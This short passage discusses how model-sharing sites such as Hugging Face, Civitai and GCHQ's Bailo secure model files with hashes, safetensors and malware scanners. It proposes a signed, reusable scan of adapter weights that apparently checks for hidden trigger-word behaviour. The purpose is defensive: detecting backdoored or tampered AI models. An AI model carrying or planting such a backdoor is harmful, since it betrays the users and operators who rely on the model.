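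The sharing sites follow the advice on files fairly well, and routinely use hashes, safetensors and malware scans. Bailo, the model registry of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, also takes this approach by default. GCHQ's *Scanning Files* names ClamAV and ModelScan, which look for malware and for code hidden in model files. Signatures are less common. Hugging Face, Civitai, Arc en Ciel and GCHQ don't describe any scan that measures how an adapter's weights respond to words.

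A site that adopted a weight scan could publish the result as one of CoSAI's property claims. The site would sign a statement giving the adapter's hash, its score and the version of the scanner used. Other sites that trusted the signer could reuse the result without repeating the scan. The statement would apply only to that exact file, so every merged or edited version would need a new one.
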